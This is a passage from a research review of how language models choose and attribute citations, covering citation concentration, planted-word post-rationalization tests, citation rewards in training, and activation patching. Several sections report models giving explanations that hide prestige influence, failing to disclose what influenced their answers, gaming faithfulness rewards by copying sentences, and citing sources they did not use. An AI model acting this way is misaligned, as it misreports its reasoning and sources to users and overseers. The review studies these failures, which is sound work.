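Models also agree when the prompts ask more specific questions. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend one of ten papers for each of 250 research questions in computer science. Two models chose the same paper 43.9% of the time on average, compared with about 10% by chance. The only models from different vendors that agreed more than 60% of the time were the three frontier models, from OpenAI,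 Google and Anthropic. But some papers probably answered the question better than others, so competent models should agree to some extent.

Agreement is lower when models cite from memory. In Naser's audit, usually 15% to 25% of the distinct titles given by a pair of models came from both. This is still far above chance, since the models could name any paper in the literature.

Because the models share most of their preferences, using several of them does little to spread citations. If papers were picked at random, the answers to two different prompts would share 0.83 papers on average (10 × 10 ÷ 120). Answers from a typical single model shared about 1.33, which is 0.50 more than chance. An even mixture of all eleven models reduced this excess by 28%, to 0.36.

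Alemohammad and colleagues also searched for the mixture of models that would reduce the excess most. The best mixture used only the three least concentrated models and still left about 55% of the excess. The best single model left 60%, so most of the improvement came from avoiding the most concentrated models rather than from combining models.

### Wording, names and prestige

The models may have seen these papers during training, along with later papers that cite them. To test whether the preference depended on familiar wording, Alemohammad and colleagues had each of the eleven models rewrite all 120 titles and abstracts. GPT-5 mini then answered the original prompts again with each rewritten set.

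Four of the rewritten sets kept the content but no more than 5% of the original five-word sequences, as the researchers required. GPT-5 mini's preference scores for these sets correlated with its original scores at 0.96 to 1.00. The correlation fell to about 0.92 for two sets that summarised the abstracts instead of paraphrasing them.

In another experiment, the researchers moved each title and abstract to a different record, with a different surname, year and set of places in the panels. GPT-5 mini's preferences moved almost entirely with the text. The researchers attribute about 89% of the variation in its scores to content, 5% to the invented surnames and years, and the rest to chance features such as list order. The swap gave a similar result with GPT-4.1 mini, but the researchers did not repeat it with the other nine models.

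Oddly, an invented surname had some effect. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) attached invented authors to real references and found a more systematic effect of names. GPT-4o selected papers with male names more often than expected when the list had more authors of one gender than the other, but not when the numbers were equal.

The paraphrase test makes memorised phrases an unlikely explanation for the models' preferences, but the models could still be responding to words that often appear together in papers on distillation rather than to what the abstracts claim. The researchers checked that each rewrite preserved the content by comparing its density of terms such as "teacher", "student" and "distill" with that of the original, so the valid rewrites lost the original phrases but kept much of the field's technical language. A simple statistical model that counted only words and pairs of words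 could also predict the language models' average preference for papers that were not used to fit it, with a correlation of 0.49.

Real search tools usually show authors, venues and citation counts too. Jinadu and colleagues tested the effect of these details by swapping them between high- and low-prestige papers while keeping the titles and abstracts fixed. The recommendation changed in 39.2% of cases. Some of these changes were probably random, because the models ran at default settings, which can give different answers to the same prompt. But randomness alone wouldn't explain why the papers that started with the most prestigious details fell from 52.1% of recommendations to 32.5% after losing them.

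Telling the models to ignore prestige helped only partly. With the strongest instruction, the share of explanations that mentioned prestige fell from 31.6% to 7.6%, while the share of recommendations that changed fell only from 44.2% to 31.4%. A model's stated reasons therefore don't reliably show whether prestige affected its choice.

### Whether experts would choose the same papers

The shared preference may just reflect relevance. Every prompt named the same topic, distillation, and some of the 120 papers are closer to it than others. The models favoured "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features" and neglected a paper on detecting objects in 3D, which is sensible for a review of that topic. The researchers built an index that counts core terms such as "student" and subtracts the number of application terms such as "video" and "medical". The index correlated at 0.54 with the models' average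 preference.

To test whether competent readers would choose the same way as the models, Alemohammad and colleagues gave 53 of the prompts to eight researchers who knew the distillation literature. The experts saw the same panels and had the same limit of ten. The twelve papers they cited most received 18.9% of their citations, compared with 18.7% under random picking. The random figure is higher than before because chance makes citation counts more uneven when there are fewer prompts. The experts left two papers uncited, and random picking would leave about 1.6 on average. On the same prompts, the models gave their top twelve papers 24.5% to 31.9% of citations and left 8 to 26 papers uncited.

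The experts only selected papers, while the models also wrote about them. But when the researchers asked the models only for a list of citations, every model's citations were still more concentrated than the experts' selections. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 never cited 53 of the 120 papers.

The main weakness is that one person completed 41 of the 53 prompts. The other seven experts completed 12 between them, and each paper appeared about three times in those 12. That is far too few to show what the seven had in common, so the result mainly describes one person. On the 41 prompts alone, that person's top twelve papers received 19.6% of the citations, compared with 19.9% under random picking.

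This result is also ambiguous. Someone who ticked ten papers without reading the abstracts would have produced much the same numbers. The experts' choices in one half of the prompts did not predict their choices in the other half, although the topic never changed. A person working through dozens of nearly identical prompts might choose hastily or deliberately vary the selection. The researchers estimate that an expert preference up to 7.5% as strong as the average model's could have gone undetected, but this does not show whether a careful expert would have a stronger one.

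The comparison therefore shows that the models' preference is not inevitable, but relevance could still explain it. A better test would be to ask several experts to rate how central each paper is to the topic, without limiting them to ten papers.

### When generated papers join the collection

Alemohammad and colleagues also repeated the task over twelve rounds. After each round, they added the 120 papers it had produced to the collection for the next round. They used eight models from OpenAI and Google, because the Claude models did not keep to the citation limit over repeated rounds. By the last round, the collection had 1,440 papers, and only two or three of the 30 in a typical panel were real.

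When a real paper appeared, the models cited it 33% of the time in the first round and 63% in the last. But because so few real papers appeared, their share of all citations fell from 100% to about 16%. Reduced competition explains part of the rise in the citation rate. Within a single round, the same real paper tended to receive more citations when its panel contained fewer other real papers. The models also cited later generations of generated papers less often than the first, perhaps because the later ones were worse.

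Citations never affected which papers appeared in later panels. In a real literature they would, because a cited paper is easier to find. The experiment therefore leaves out a process that could make the concentration worse.

### An absorbed consensus or a judgment of the text

The researchers leave open two explanations for the shared preference. The models may have learned during training which kinds of work authors usually cite when they discuss distillation. This would be citation by association, even if the models had learned a pattern among ideas rather than exact words. Alternatively, the models may have developed similar judgments of what a citable paper reads like, which they could apply to a paper that nobody has cited.

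The second explanation requires abstracts to contain clues about how often people will cite the papers, and they do. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, gave models the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers from the same field and period and asked which had more citations. GPT-5.4 was right for 81.6% of pairs. It may have known some of these papers, but a smaller model improved from 71.7% to 83.1% after the researchers trained it on citation comparisons, and they tested it on papers published after those in its training set. Models can therefore learn to judge citability from the text, though the training used the field's citation habits as the standard.

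*LLM-Metrics* (2026) provides weaker evidence against the idea that models simply remember citation counts. Across 17 models, how well a model remembered a paper correlated at only 0.15 with the paper's citation count. The relationship was stronger for papers from 2024 than for those from 2023, although the 2024 papers had almost no citations when the models were trained.

The repeated rounds may favour the first explanation. The models' citation rates correlated at 0.68 for real papers but only 0.20 for generated ones. If the models had similar judgments of what a citable paper reads like, they should agree about generated papers too. But they could not have absorbed a consensus about papers that had never been published. This argument works only if the models were judging the same generated papers, because low agreement would be unsurprising if each judged papers from its own rounds.

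Alemohammad and colleagues do not report how the preference relates to the papers' real citation counts. Even a strong relationship would fit both explanations, since papers that read as citable tend to get cited. A more informative test would use papers for which the two explanations predict different results, such as rarely cited papers whose abstracts closely resemble those of highly cited ones.

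### Why the experiment does not measure support

The analysis counts which papers each answer cites and ignores the sentences that cite them. If a model cited the same ten papers at every opportunity, its citations would look extremely concentrated, even if it described each paper accurately. The analysis would find nothing unusual about a model that chose papers at random and attached them to the wrong sentences.

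The task also lets a model choose its papers first and then write sentences to suit them. The topic is so broad that almost any of the 30 papers can support some sentence in a review, and a model therefore seldom has to choose between a paper it prefers and one that supports its sentence.

A variant of the study could test cases where support and the shared preference conflict. Researchers could take one specific finding from each of the 120 abstracts and reword it so that a model can't identify the source by matching words. After checking that only one paper in a panel of 30 supports the finding, they would ask the model to cite a single paper from that panel for it. The existing preference scores already identify the papers that each model favours and neglects. A model that chooses by support should find the right source about equally often for both groups, while one that follows the shared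 preference should often replace a neglected source with a favoured paper. A model might also pass this test and still favour the same papers in an open-ended review, which would mean that the preference mainly affects choices where several papers support the claim.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) does separate topic from support, although it tests whether models can check legal citations rather than how they choose them. The study moved citations to a different page of the same case. The new page often concerned the same dispute and law but did not contain the cited point. Eight models, one of them tested with and without reasoning, detected between 38% and 61% of these errors. They also wrongly flagged between 10% and 44% of the correct citations. The study attributes the missed errors to models accepting an overlap in topic as support. Most of the altered citations came with a direct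 quotation, so the researchers also told the models to check that the quoted words were on the page. Every model then caught more of the errors but also rejected more of the correct citations.

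## Four planted words that move a citation

Wallat and colleagues suspect that when a model post-rationalizes, writing its answer first and finding a source afterwards, it sometimes chooses the source only by matching words. For example, a model that already knows the capital of Germany might look for the word "Berlin" and cite a document that only praises the city's nightlife.

To test this, the experimenters first have a model answer a question from several passages and add citations. They then copy a few words of the answer into a passage that the model did not cite for those words, and have the model answer the question again. The original source is still there, and the altered passage has gained only a few words, so a model that cites the source it used should keep its citation.

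### The original test on Command R+

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. They gave it questions from Natural Questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. Cohere's prompt has the model predict which passages are relevant, predict which ones to cite, write an answer without citations, and then write one with citations.

The planted text was usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". The experimenters added it to one of three kinds of document: a random one, one that the model had judged relevant but not cited, or one that it had cited for a different statement. The original statement reappeared in the new answer in 63% to 70% of cases, so the experimenters could check its citation. The model cited the altered document for 12% of these statements when the document was random, 57% when it was judged relevant but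 not cited, and 55% when it was cited for a different statement.

The paper's summary reports the highest of these figures as a finding that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That overstates the result, because 57% is the rate in one artificial condition, not among the citations Command R+ ordinarily produces. The rate falls to between 36% and 40% if we include the cases in which the statement did not reappear and count those citations as unmoved. Command R+ can also attach several citations to one statement, so it may sometimes have added a citation to the altered document while keeping the original one.

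### Heath Ledger and the cartoon

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about Ledger that mentions the role. Passage 4 summarised the plot of a Batman cartoon and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4.

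For each question, BM25 selected five passages of about 100 tokens based on the words they shared with the question. Under the prompt, the model had to use only these passages, end every sentence with exactly one citation, and reply "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer. Because each sentence has only one citation, the model can cite the altered passage only by dropping its original source, which makes the result easier to interpret than with Command R+.

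Khan and Bhuyan always planted the four consecutive words of the sentence that contained the most characters. They put them in one of three places:

- a retrieved passage that the answer did not cite, which was their main test
- a passage that the answer cited, but for a different sentence
- a passage from a different question, which replaced one of the uncited passages.

They then found the sentence in the new answer that best matched the original and checked whether it cited the altered passage. Unlike Wallat and colleagues, they kept the cases in which the planted words did not reappear. The same four words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody had planted anything, so their reappearance doesn't show that the planting worked.

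### Subtracting the citations that would have happened anyway

A model might cite the altered passage even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore added a control with nothing planted, which the original study lacked, and calculated

attributable rate = share citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them.

In the main test, the researchers could work out the control result in advance. Removing the four planted words restores the original input exactly. The model always chose the most likely next token, so it would repeat its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that sentence. The control rate is therefore zero, and the whole raw rate counts as an effect of planting the words.

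The control for passages from other questions required new runs because the experimenters had changed the passage as well as added words to it. Without the planted words, the models cited the unrelated passage in 17 of 7,625 cases (0.2%).

The control made the most difference for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. The table shows how often the base model cited such a passage anywhere in its new answer. QAMPARI, HAGRID and RAGTruth are question-answering datasets, and QAMPARI's questions have several correct answers.

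| Dataset | With planted words | Without planted words | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 |
| QAMPARI | 78.9% | 100% | −21.1 |
| HAGRID | 82.0% | 100% | −18.0 |
| RAGTruth | 89.6% | 100% | −10.4 |

Khan and Bhuyan picked these passages because the first answer cited them, so the citation rate without planting had to be 100% and could only fall. Counted this way, the test cannot detect post-rationalization, even though raw rates of 79% to 90% would look like strong evidence of it on their own. The negative differences don't show that the planted words made the model less likely to cite the passages, either, because any change to the input can alter an answer.

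An effect does appear when we count only citations on the sentence that supplied the planted words. The attributable rates are then 13.0% on Natural Questions and QAMPARI, 19.7% on HAGRID and 10.6% on RAGTruth, but only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

This correction may not apply to the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for the same kind of passage, because they describe checking the citation on the original statement, where a passage cited for something else has no built-in advantage. But without a control, we can't tell how many of those citations would have changed anyway.

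### How often the planted words worked

In the main test, the base model moved its citation to the altered passage for 3% to 15% of sentences, depending on the dataset. The rates were lower when the passage came from a different question.

| Dataset | Retrieved but uncited passage (95% confidence interval) | Passage from a different question |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% (10.4–17.8) | 10.8% |
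| QAMPARI | 9.1% (6.2–12.0) | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% (11.8–18.2) | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% (1.8–3.9) | 2.1% |

Khan and Bhuyan give the main result as roughly one citation in seven on the three datasets that use Wikipedia, though the combined count, 145 of 1,123, is closer to one in eight. The rate is lower on RAGTruth, which uses ordinary web pages and has longer answers, but Khan and Bhuyan could not establish which of these differences explains it.

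All of these rates are far below 57%. The studies used different models, planted different amounts of text and had different rules for citations, so the gap doesn't show that Qwen cites more faithfully than Command R+.

Most citations did not move, but this does not prove that the model cited sources because they supported the sentence. The original source probably still shared more words with the sentence than the altered passage did. Khan and Bhuyan also always put the planted words at the end of the passage, and a model may give extra weight to words in that position.

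### Whether the planted words are support

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model that cites the altered passage may be following its instructions rather than failing. The prompt tells the model to answer from the passages, and the planted words put part of the answer in the altered one. Khan and Bhuyan did not check any of the moved citations by hand to see which explanation is right.

The objection is weak in the Heath Ledger case. "Heath Ledger plays the" ends before the role, and nothing else in passage 4 connects Ledger with the film, so a careful reader would not take the passage as support for the model's sentence. But the rule for choosing the words is based only on their length. It would take "Eiffel Tower was completed" from "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889", leaving out the date, but it would take all of "Canberra is Australia's capital", and the altered passage would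 then fully support the claim. Sorting the existing results by whether the planted words state the answer would show how much of the effect comes from cases like Canberra.

The main test has another weakness. Khan and Bhuyan write that the altered passage has nothing in common with the claim except the planted words, but a retrieved passage is often about the same subject. For 186 of the 499 questions from Natural Questions, all five passages came from one document. An uncited passage may therefore have supported the sentence before it was altered, and the four words may only have changed which of two good sources the model cited. The same could be true of the documents behind the 57% figure, since Command R+ had judged them relevant. Using a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence doesn't solve the problem, because that passage is also likely to be on the subject.

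Passages from different questions are very unlikely to have supported the sentence before the words were planted. The lower rates for these passages suggest that a shared subject contributed to the main result. But the planted words still moved between 2% and 11% of citations, so a shared subject cannot be the whole explanation. This variant does not solve the Canberra problem, because a complete statement of the answer supports the sentence wherever it appears.

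That objection applies less to the random documents in the original study, because a fragment such as "Emperor penguin" makes no claim. Their 12% rate is therefore better evidence of word matching than the 57% rate, even without a control.

None of the variants fully separates the words from their meaning. An experimenter could do this by planting the same four words in scrambled order, such as "the plays Ledger Heath". If citations moved just as often, shared words would be enough to explain the effect. If they didn't move, the model must have been responding to what the original phrase appeared to state.

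### Whether the first citation was unfaithful

A citation may have been faithful before the planted words moved it. If Qwen took its answer from the article about Ledger, its first citation was faithful, and the planted words made only the second one worse. Conversely, a model that post-rationalizes carefully, always citing the best support, would resist the planted words even though all its citations were unfaithful. The rate of 14.0% is therefore only the share of citations that four words could move, and the share that are unfaithful could be higher or lower.

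The second citation is easier to criticise because the model had already given the same answer before the words were planted, so it did not need them. They could still have influenced the answer the second time. Wallat and colleagues concede that, in their test, they assume the added text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer. They write that checking this would mean investigating the model's internal states, as van Dort and Heuss do.

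The three variants and the control all keep the original source, so none of them can show whether the first answer depended on it. The direct test is to remove the article about Heath Ledger and see whether Qwen still names him. If it does, its answer did not depend on the article. Khan and Bhuyan did not run this test. They assume that Qwen could name him without the article, which is plausible for such a famous role.

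Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave Llama-3.1-70B a yes-or-no question with a set of documents, about nine on average, and asked which one would change its decision most if removed. Naphade then removed each document in turn and measured the change. The model had named the right document for only 26% of 200 questions, compared with roughly 11% for a random guess among nine. The score is low partly because documents changed this model's answer for only about 12% of the full dataset, so in many cases even the most influential one may have mattered very little.

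In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether eleven leading models disclose the influence of a user's suggestion. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present, but no more than once in four attempts when it was absent. Nine of the models credited only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. The results show that models can be poor at reporting what their answers depend on, although the study tested users' suggestions rather than retrieved passages.

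### Agents trained to find correct answers

Developers increasingly train models to search by rewarding them for correct answers. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a question several times, a program compares each final answer with the known answer, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether this training also makes citations more faithful. They studied three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, whose developers all started from the same Qwen model, so any difference from that model should come from the extra training.

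The table gives the attributable rates in the main test. A lower rate means that the planted words moved fewer citations.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was detectably better than the base model. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did worse by 3.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8). R-Search's rate was higher than the base model's on all four datasets, but none of these differences was significant when the altered passage came from a different question.

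The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven points. To produce a drop that large, an agent would have had to halve the base model's rate on Natural Questions. On RAGTruth it was impossible, because the base rate was only 2.9%. The confidence interval for Search-R1 on Natural Questions runs from 6.9 points better than the base model to 4.2 points worse. These results make it unlikely that training on correct answers nearly eliminates the behaviour, but such training could still reduce it moderately.

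The test also differed from the agents' training, in which they learned to search repeatedly. Here they received five fixed passages and had to answer at once in an unfamiliar format. This kept the evidence equal but may have changed how the agents behaved. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, so the rates compared for the two models come from different selections of questions. The comparison also includes no model that received the same training material without reinforcement learning, so it cannot isolate the effect of the rewards.

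### What happens when citations earn a reward

We would not expect these agents to cite better, because their rewards did not depend on citing the right passage. Rewarding answers alone may even make citations worse. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a paper on medical question answering, argues that guessing from memory and adding a superficial citation is easier than working from the evidence, so training favours guessing. Its method rewards a correct answer only if the citations support the answer's claims.

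Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, found a decline of this kind. They broke complex questions into about ten facts each and counted how many the agent established with support from the pages it cited. A 30-billion-parameter agent averaged 6.2 supported facts before reinforcement learning and 5.3 after training that rewarded only correct answers. When supported facts also earned a reward, the average was 6.6. The comparison used only questions that all versions of the agent could solve, so the decline was not due to wrong answers.

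The difference was much larger in *RSAT* (2026), in which small models answered questions about tables and cited individual cells. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.977 for faithfulness with a reward for it and 0.117 without one. Without the reward, the model still cited real cells in the correct format, but chose them essentially at random. Its answers scored slightly higher, at 0.635 instead of 0.619, so the citation problem could not be detected from answer quality alone.

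In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write long research reports, rewarding it for content and citations. Citation precision, which measures whether citations support their claims, rose from 65.3 to 90.5. Citation recall, which measures whether claims have the support they need, rose from 51.6 to 71.6. It is unclear how much of this came from the citation reward. Switching that reward off after 650 training steps did not lower the overall scores, but the model had already trained with it, and the comparison does not include separate citation scores.

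Automatic judges can also be too lenient. When only a source's title is available, one of the prompts that Shao and colleagues used to check support has the judge accept the source if the title suggests that the paper is relevant, so topical relevance counts as support in those cases.

A model may also earn the reward in ways that don't improve its answers. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that models can raise a faithfulness reward by copying sentences from the passages. The automatic checker marked models' own sentences as unsupported 3.2 to 3.7 times as often as copied ones, so copying earned a higher reward. The paper's remedy is to reward only supported sentences that the model wrote itself.

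A model can still get a reward for support without having used the source. Khan and Bhuyan propose a penalty during training whenever planted words move a citation. But this penalty would have the same problems as the test. It would punish a model for citing a passage that the planted words had turned into a good source, and if the words always came at the end of a passage, the model could learn to ignore endings.

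Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, based their reward on removal instead:

reward = log P(statement | cited sentences only) − log P(statement | everything except the cited sentences),

where P is the probability that the model gives to its own statement. The reward is high if the cited sentences are enough to produce the statement and the rest of the text is not. Together with a method that generates several possible citations and keeps the best, this raised a combined score for citation precision and recall from 73.8 to 79.1. The score again measures support, with GPT-4o as the judge. The reward also has little to offer when a model knows the answer from memory. Both probabilities are then high whichever sentences the model cites, so the difference is close to zero in exactly the cases where post-rationalization is most likely.

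Zhou and colleagues trained models to report whether their answers depended on a piece of information. They had each model answer questions with and without the information, then fine-tuned it on its own answers with a corrected final line. That line named the information if removing it changed the answer and otherwise read "none". They scored the models by averaging their accuracy on information that had mattered and information that had not, so guessing would give 0.50. When the information was a user's suggestion, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.49 to 0.86. On passages that argued for a wrong answer, which were not part of its training, it improved from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. These gains came from imitating corrected examples, while a version that used reinforcement learning stayed near chance on user suggestions. The method has mostly been applied to one piece of information and one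 short answer at a time, whereas a RAG system may have to attribute every sentence of a long answer to one of dozens of passages. With two conflicting pieces of information, the trained models scored 0.75 to 0.79.

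## How one model decides to add a citation

Planting a few words of an answer in another passage can move a citation, but it doesn't show what happened inside the model. Van Dort and Heuss studied the internals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. They examined how the model, after answering a factual question, chooses between opening a citation with a square bracket and ending the sentence with a full stop.

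The questions came from PopQA, a dataset whose questions each ask for a single fact. The model answered each question once with a supporting document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant one. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, so any difference between the two runs had to come from the document.

### Copying activations from one run to another

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates the list layer by layer. In each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then a component called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's numbers separately. The numbers that pass through the model are its activations. At the end, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more likely.

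Activation patching tests which activations matter by overwriting some of them with values from another run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes it as a variant of causal mediation analysis, which looks for the intermediate steps through which a cause has its effect.

1. Run the model with the supporting document and save its activations.
2. Run it with the irrelevant document, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of a single attention head, with the saved value.
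3. Measure how far the model's preference moves towards opening a citation.
4. Repeat for the other components and tokens.

Activations can also be copied the other way, from the irrelevant run into the supporting one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising and the original direction denoising. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising tests whether the behaviour needs it.

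Van Dort and Heuss measured the model's preference by subtracting the logit of the full stop from the logit of the opening bracket. They then put each result on a common scale:

score = (patched − irrelevant) ÷ (supporting − irrelevant),

where each term is the logit difference in that run. Suppose the difference is +3 with the supporting document and −2 with the irrelevant one. Copying one head's output into the irrelevant run raises the difference from −2 to −1. The score is then

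(−1 − (−2)) ÷ (3 − (−2)) = 1/5 = 0.2.

Patching the head restores a fifth of the preference for citing, which is a score of 0.2 on a scale where 1 means the whole preference. That isn't enough to produce a citation, because the full stop is still about 2.7 times as likely as the bracket (e¹ ≈ 2.7).

Token-by-token copying works only if the two prompts line up, so Van Dort and Heuss matched the lengths of the names in each pair of documents and patched only examples with the same sentence structure. They also kept only pairs in which the model clearly preferred the bracket in one run and the full stop in the other.

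### From "Uganda" to the bracket

In the Kampala example, the process begins at the word "Uganda" in the document. The MLP in the first layer adds to the model's representation of the country, and later components carry this information to the second "Uganda", in the question. The question is worded the same in both runs, but copying the activation at its "Uganda" between the runs is enough to restore or break the citation. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the activation contains a kind of flag indicating that the document has already mentioned the country.

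Many attention heads and MLPs in layers 10 to 20 then add to the effect. Corrupting head 8 in layer 15 removes more than 60% of the preference for citing, but restoring a single head typically recovers only 10% to 30%.

This imbalance suggests that several conditions have to hold at once. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the logic with a component that switches on only if two others, A and B, are both on. If both are off, restoring A alone leaves the component off, but if both are on, breaking A alone switches it off. Van Dort and Heuss think the middle layers combine checks in this way. They haven't traced which component feeds which, so the checks remain a hypothesis.

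Later components shift the model's output towards the bracket. One is head 24-13 (the thirteenth in layer 24, counting from zero), and another is the MLP in layer 16, so the middle and late stages overlap. It is unclear whether these components promote a citation or suppress the end of the sentence, since either effect would raise the logit difference.

### Why the answer's role matters

Van Dort and Heuss report that the activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive in the model's decision to add a citation. We might expect them to be central if the model cites a document because it took the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may choose the citation through a shallow heuristic, matching the entity in the document with the one in the question, while a separate process produces the answer.

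However, they also describe a cluster of effects at the answer's last tokens, where signals from earlier in the prompt come together. Some effect there is unavoidable because the model predicts each new token from the position of the last one, so the decision has to reach that position by the final layer. The result presumably means the answer contributed little of its own before those signals arrived.

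Patching may also have missed part of the answer's contribution, because it detects only what differs between two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", which finds components that process the person but not those that determine that the answer should be a country. Llama can probably name the capital of Uganda without either document, so it may write "Kampala" with both. Copying its representation of the word would then change little, even if the citation depended on which word it was.

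This objection doesn't refute the result. If the model stored at the answer token the information that it had taken "Kampala" from the document, that information would differ between the runs and patching should find it. But the model could store it elsewhere. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they acknowledge that they can't say how far answering and citing share the same components.

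### Turning the components up and down

The model had behaved correctly in all the patching examples. Van Dort and Heuss then multiplied the outputs of the same components by a constant to see whether this could correct the model's mistakes.

For missed citations, the researchers multiplied the outputs of the components with scores above 0.10 by 1.2. The model then added the citation in more than 90% of cases, with almost no effect on its answers. For spurious citations, they multiplied the outputs of a stricter selection of components by 0.6, which removed 9 of the 13 citations. With so few cases, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 87%.

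These repairs show that the components affect citing, but making the model cite every document would also repair every missed citation. When van Dort and Heuss applied the change to all of PopQA, turning the components up increased correct citations and slightly increased spurious ones, and turning them down reduced both. The components therefore seem to control how readily the model cites. They may also help it tell a good source from a bad one, but this experiment gives little evidence of that.

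The same components had some effect on citations in HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one document. Van Dort and Heuss counted a citation as correct only if the model cited all the required documents and no others. Multiplying the components' outputs by 1.2 raised the share of the 6,808 questions with correct citations from 0.1% (about 7) to 2.4% (about 160). With a multiplier of 1.3, the number of answers that were right and had correct citations rose from 4 to 124.

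The starting rate was so low partly because the model didn't always use the requested format. For example, it sometimes wrote "from Document 1", which the scoring didn't count. The same model did much better in *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025), which included three worked examples in each prompt. On MuSiQue, another dataset of multi-step questions, it cited 54.3% of the required documents for the questions it answered correctly. That measure gives credit for citing only some of the documents, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

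Turning up the components on HotpotQA also raised the share of answers containing the right words from 55% to 64%. Controlling citations alone would not obviously have this effect. The components may also help the model use the documents, which would be evidence against a clean separation between answering and citing. Or the altered model may have written longer answers, which were more likely to include the right words.

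### Whether the model only matched names

The irrelevant documents were random factual sentences with the same kind of relation and names of the same length. For the question about Uganda, an irrelevant document would be something like "Lima is the capital of Peru". Only the supporting document mentions Uganda, so a model could make every decision correctly by matching names.

A model that checked for support could make the same decisions. It would also need to recognise that the document and the question are about the same country, so patching would probably find similar activity at "Uganda". If the model then checked whether the document was about capitals, patching would tend to miss that step because both documents are about capitals. The experiment was therefore likely to find name matching whether or not the model did anything more.

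The flag at the second "Uganda" is similarly ambiguous. By that point, the model has processed the whole document, so the activation could also contain the information that Uganda's capital is Kampala. Patching copies any such information along with the flag.

Telling the explanations apart requires documents that either name Uganda or support the answer, but not both. In the table, the answer is always "The capital of Uganda is Kampala".

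| Document | If the model matches names | If the model checks support |
|---|---|---|
| Kampala is the capital of Uganda. | Cites | Cites |
| Lima is the capital of Peru. | Does not cite | Does not cite |
| Kampala is the pride of Uganda. | Cites | Does not cite |
| Entebbe is the capital of Uganda. | Cites | Does not cite |
| Kampala is the capital of Kenya's western neighbour. | Does not cite | Cites |

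Van Dort and Heuss tested only the kinds of document in the first two rows. Patching between the documents in the first and third rows would be more informative, since both documents name Kampala and Uganda. Any component that affected the citation would have to be responding to the difference between "capital" and "pride".

In another study, Buchmann and Gurevych gave the same model yes-or-no questions about invented entities, each with 20 documents. When it answered correctly, it cited the right document 99.3% of the time. Word matching with BM25 found the right document for only 68.3% of the questions, even though its query included the correct answer, so the model was evidently doing more than counting shared words. But a retriever that compares embeddings found the right document every time. Matching the subject was therefore enough to find it, and the model may still have relied on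 names.

Their results on multi-step questions fit name matching less well. One question was when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document states that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. On such questions, models usually found the document containing the final answer more often than the documents needed for earlier steps. If models mainly matched names in the question, we would expect them to favour the document that names the country. The answer may therefore matter more when the model has several documents to choose from.

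Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) report the closest existing test to the Entebbe row in *Cited but Unused*. They replaced a value in the retrieved passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked the question again. They concluded that the model had used the passages if it gave the false value, and that it had answered from memory if it repeated the original. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered from memory in 70 of 446 cases (15.7%). It added a citation in 66 of those 70, although none of the passages still contained the value it gave.

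The model cited passages on the right subject even when they contradicted its answer, as name matching predicts. It may instead have been imitating the two worked examples in the prompt, which included citations. To tell these explanations apart, Abbas and colleagues would have to repeat the test with passages about other subjects. If the model cited those just as often, name matching would not explain the citations.

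### Removing passages and watching the answer

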